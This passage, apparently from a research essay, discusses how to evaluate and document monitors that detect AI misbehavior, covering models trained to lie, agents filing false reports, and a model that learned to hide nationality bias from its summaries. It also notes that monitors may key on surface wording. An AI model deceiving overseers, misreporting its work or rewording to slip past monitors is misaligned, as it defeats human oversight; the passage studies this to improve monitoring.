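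Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem, because the model may come to believe the false statement or produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained for such tests and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For their own models, the researchers looked for the hidden belief in the chain of thought. This favored monitors that read the chain of thought, which partly explains why one of them reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

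Even factual claims can be hard to label. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected because the records did not show what had happened. In another case, an agent reported that installing packages had created a file. The annotators accepted this as a normal effect of the command, but the automated checker flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) calls the lack of fully verifiable labels a central challenge in evaluating misbehavior monitors. It measures whether monitors detect misconduct, but doesn't study what triggers their verdicts.

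Training can also change how a model's behavior relates to its words, whereas the shadows in a photograph follow the same rules whatever detectors exist. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training final outputs to look good may also put pressure on the reasoning before them, because shared parts of the network produce both. Smith and colleagues describe a model whose training rewarded bias against loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe those applicants more critically. A matched-pair result therefore applies to the version of the model tested and may not hold after further training.

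Because of these differences, image studies can only suggest that misbehavior monitors rely on surface features. The studies prove that a learned classifier can score well while responding mostly to something other than the visible content, as Corvi2023 did, but the surface features of a log may be weaker or less consistent than a generation trace. Measuring how often monitors rely on such features requires experiments on monitors.

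### What to put in a monitor's documentation

Accuracy alone can hide the difference between Monitors A and B. On a benchmark where every false report is emphatic and every true one is plain, A would have a balanced accuracy of 0.91 and B would have 0.95. Documentation should therefore include matched-pair effects as well as accuracy, with the alarm rate in each version, the average change in score and the number of cases. It should also include the alarm rate for honest reports of failure, because a monitor that often flags them would penalize agents for admitting problems.

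Several other details affect how far a reader can rely on these figures:

- **The label:** whether it means a false statement, an unsupported one or an intent to deceive.
- **The examples:** who or what wrote them, and whether the same source wrote both the honest and the dishonest ones.
- **The threshold:** how the developer chose it, and on what data. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the threshold code for a published probe. Correcting it lowered the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.
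- **The versions:** which monitor and which monitored model the developer tested, so that others know when to repeat the test.

A monitor's written rationale needs to be tested separately from its score. When an alarm cites failed tests, the developer can edit the log to show those tests passing and report how often this lowers the score more than an irrelevant edit of similar size does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes disclosures for monitoring written reasoning, and matched-pair results like these would be useful there.

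Until someone has tested the rationales, a reviewer can still use them to find evidence. If a monitor cites three failed tests, the reviewer can check the log for them. Finding them confirms that the agent's report was false, which may be all the reviewer needs for that case, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a false report that was worded differently.
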